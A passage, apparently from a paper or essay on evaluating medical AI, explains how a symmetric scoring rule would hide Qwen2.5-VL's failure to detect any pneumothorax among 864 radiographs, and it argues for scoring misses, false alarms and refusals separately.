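The rule would also miss the failure that Kale and Bajwa found. Qwen2.5-VL labelled all 864 radiographs as free of pneumothorax, with an average confidence of 97.6%. If each of those answers counted as fully confident, the model would gain 4,320 points on the 432 radiographs without a pneumothorax and lose 4,320 on the 432 with one. Its total would be zero, the same as answering "I don't know" every time. A developer who wants to distinguish a model that denies every pneumothorax from one that refers every patient to a radiologist has to count misses, false alarms and refusals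 separately, or subtract more points for a confident miss than for a false alarm.
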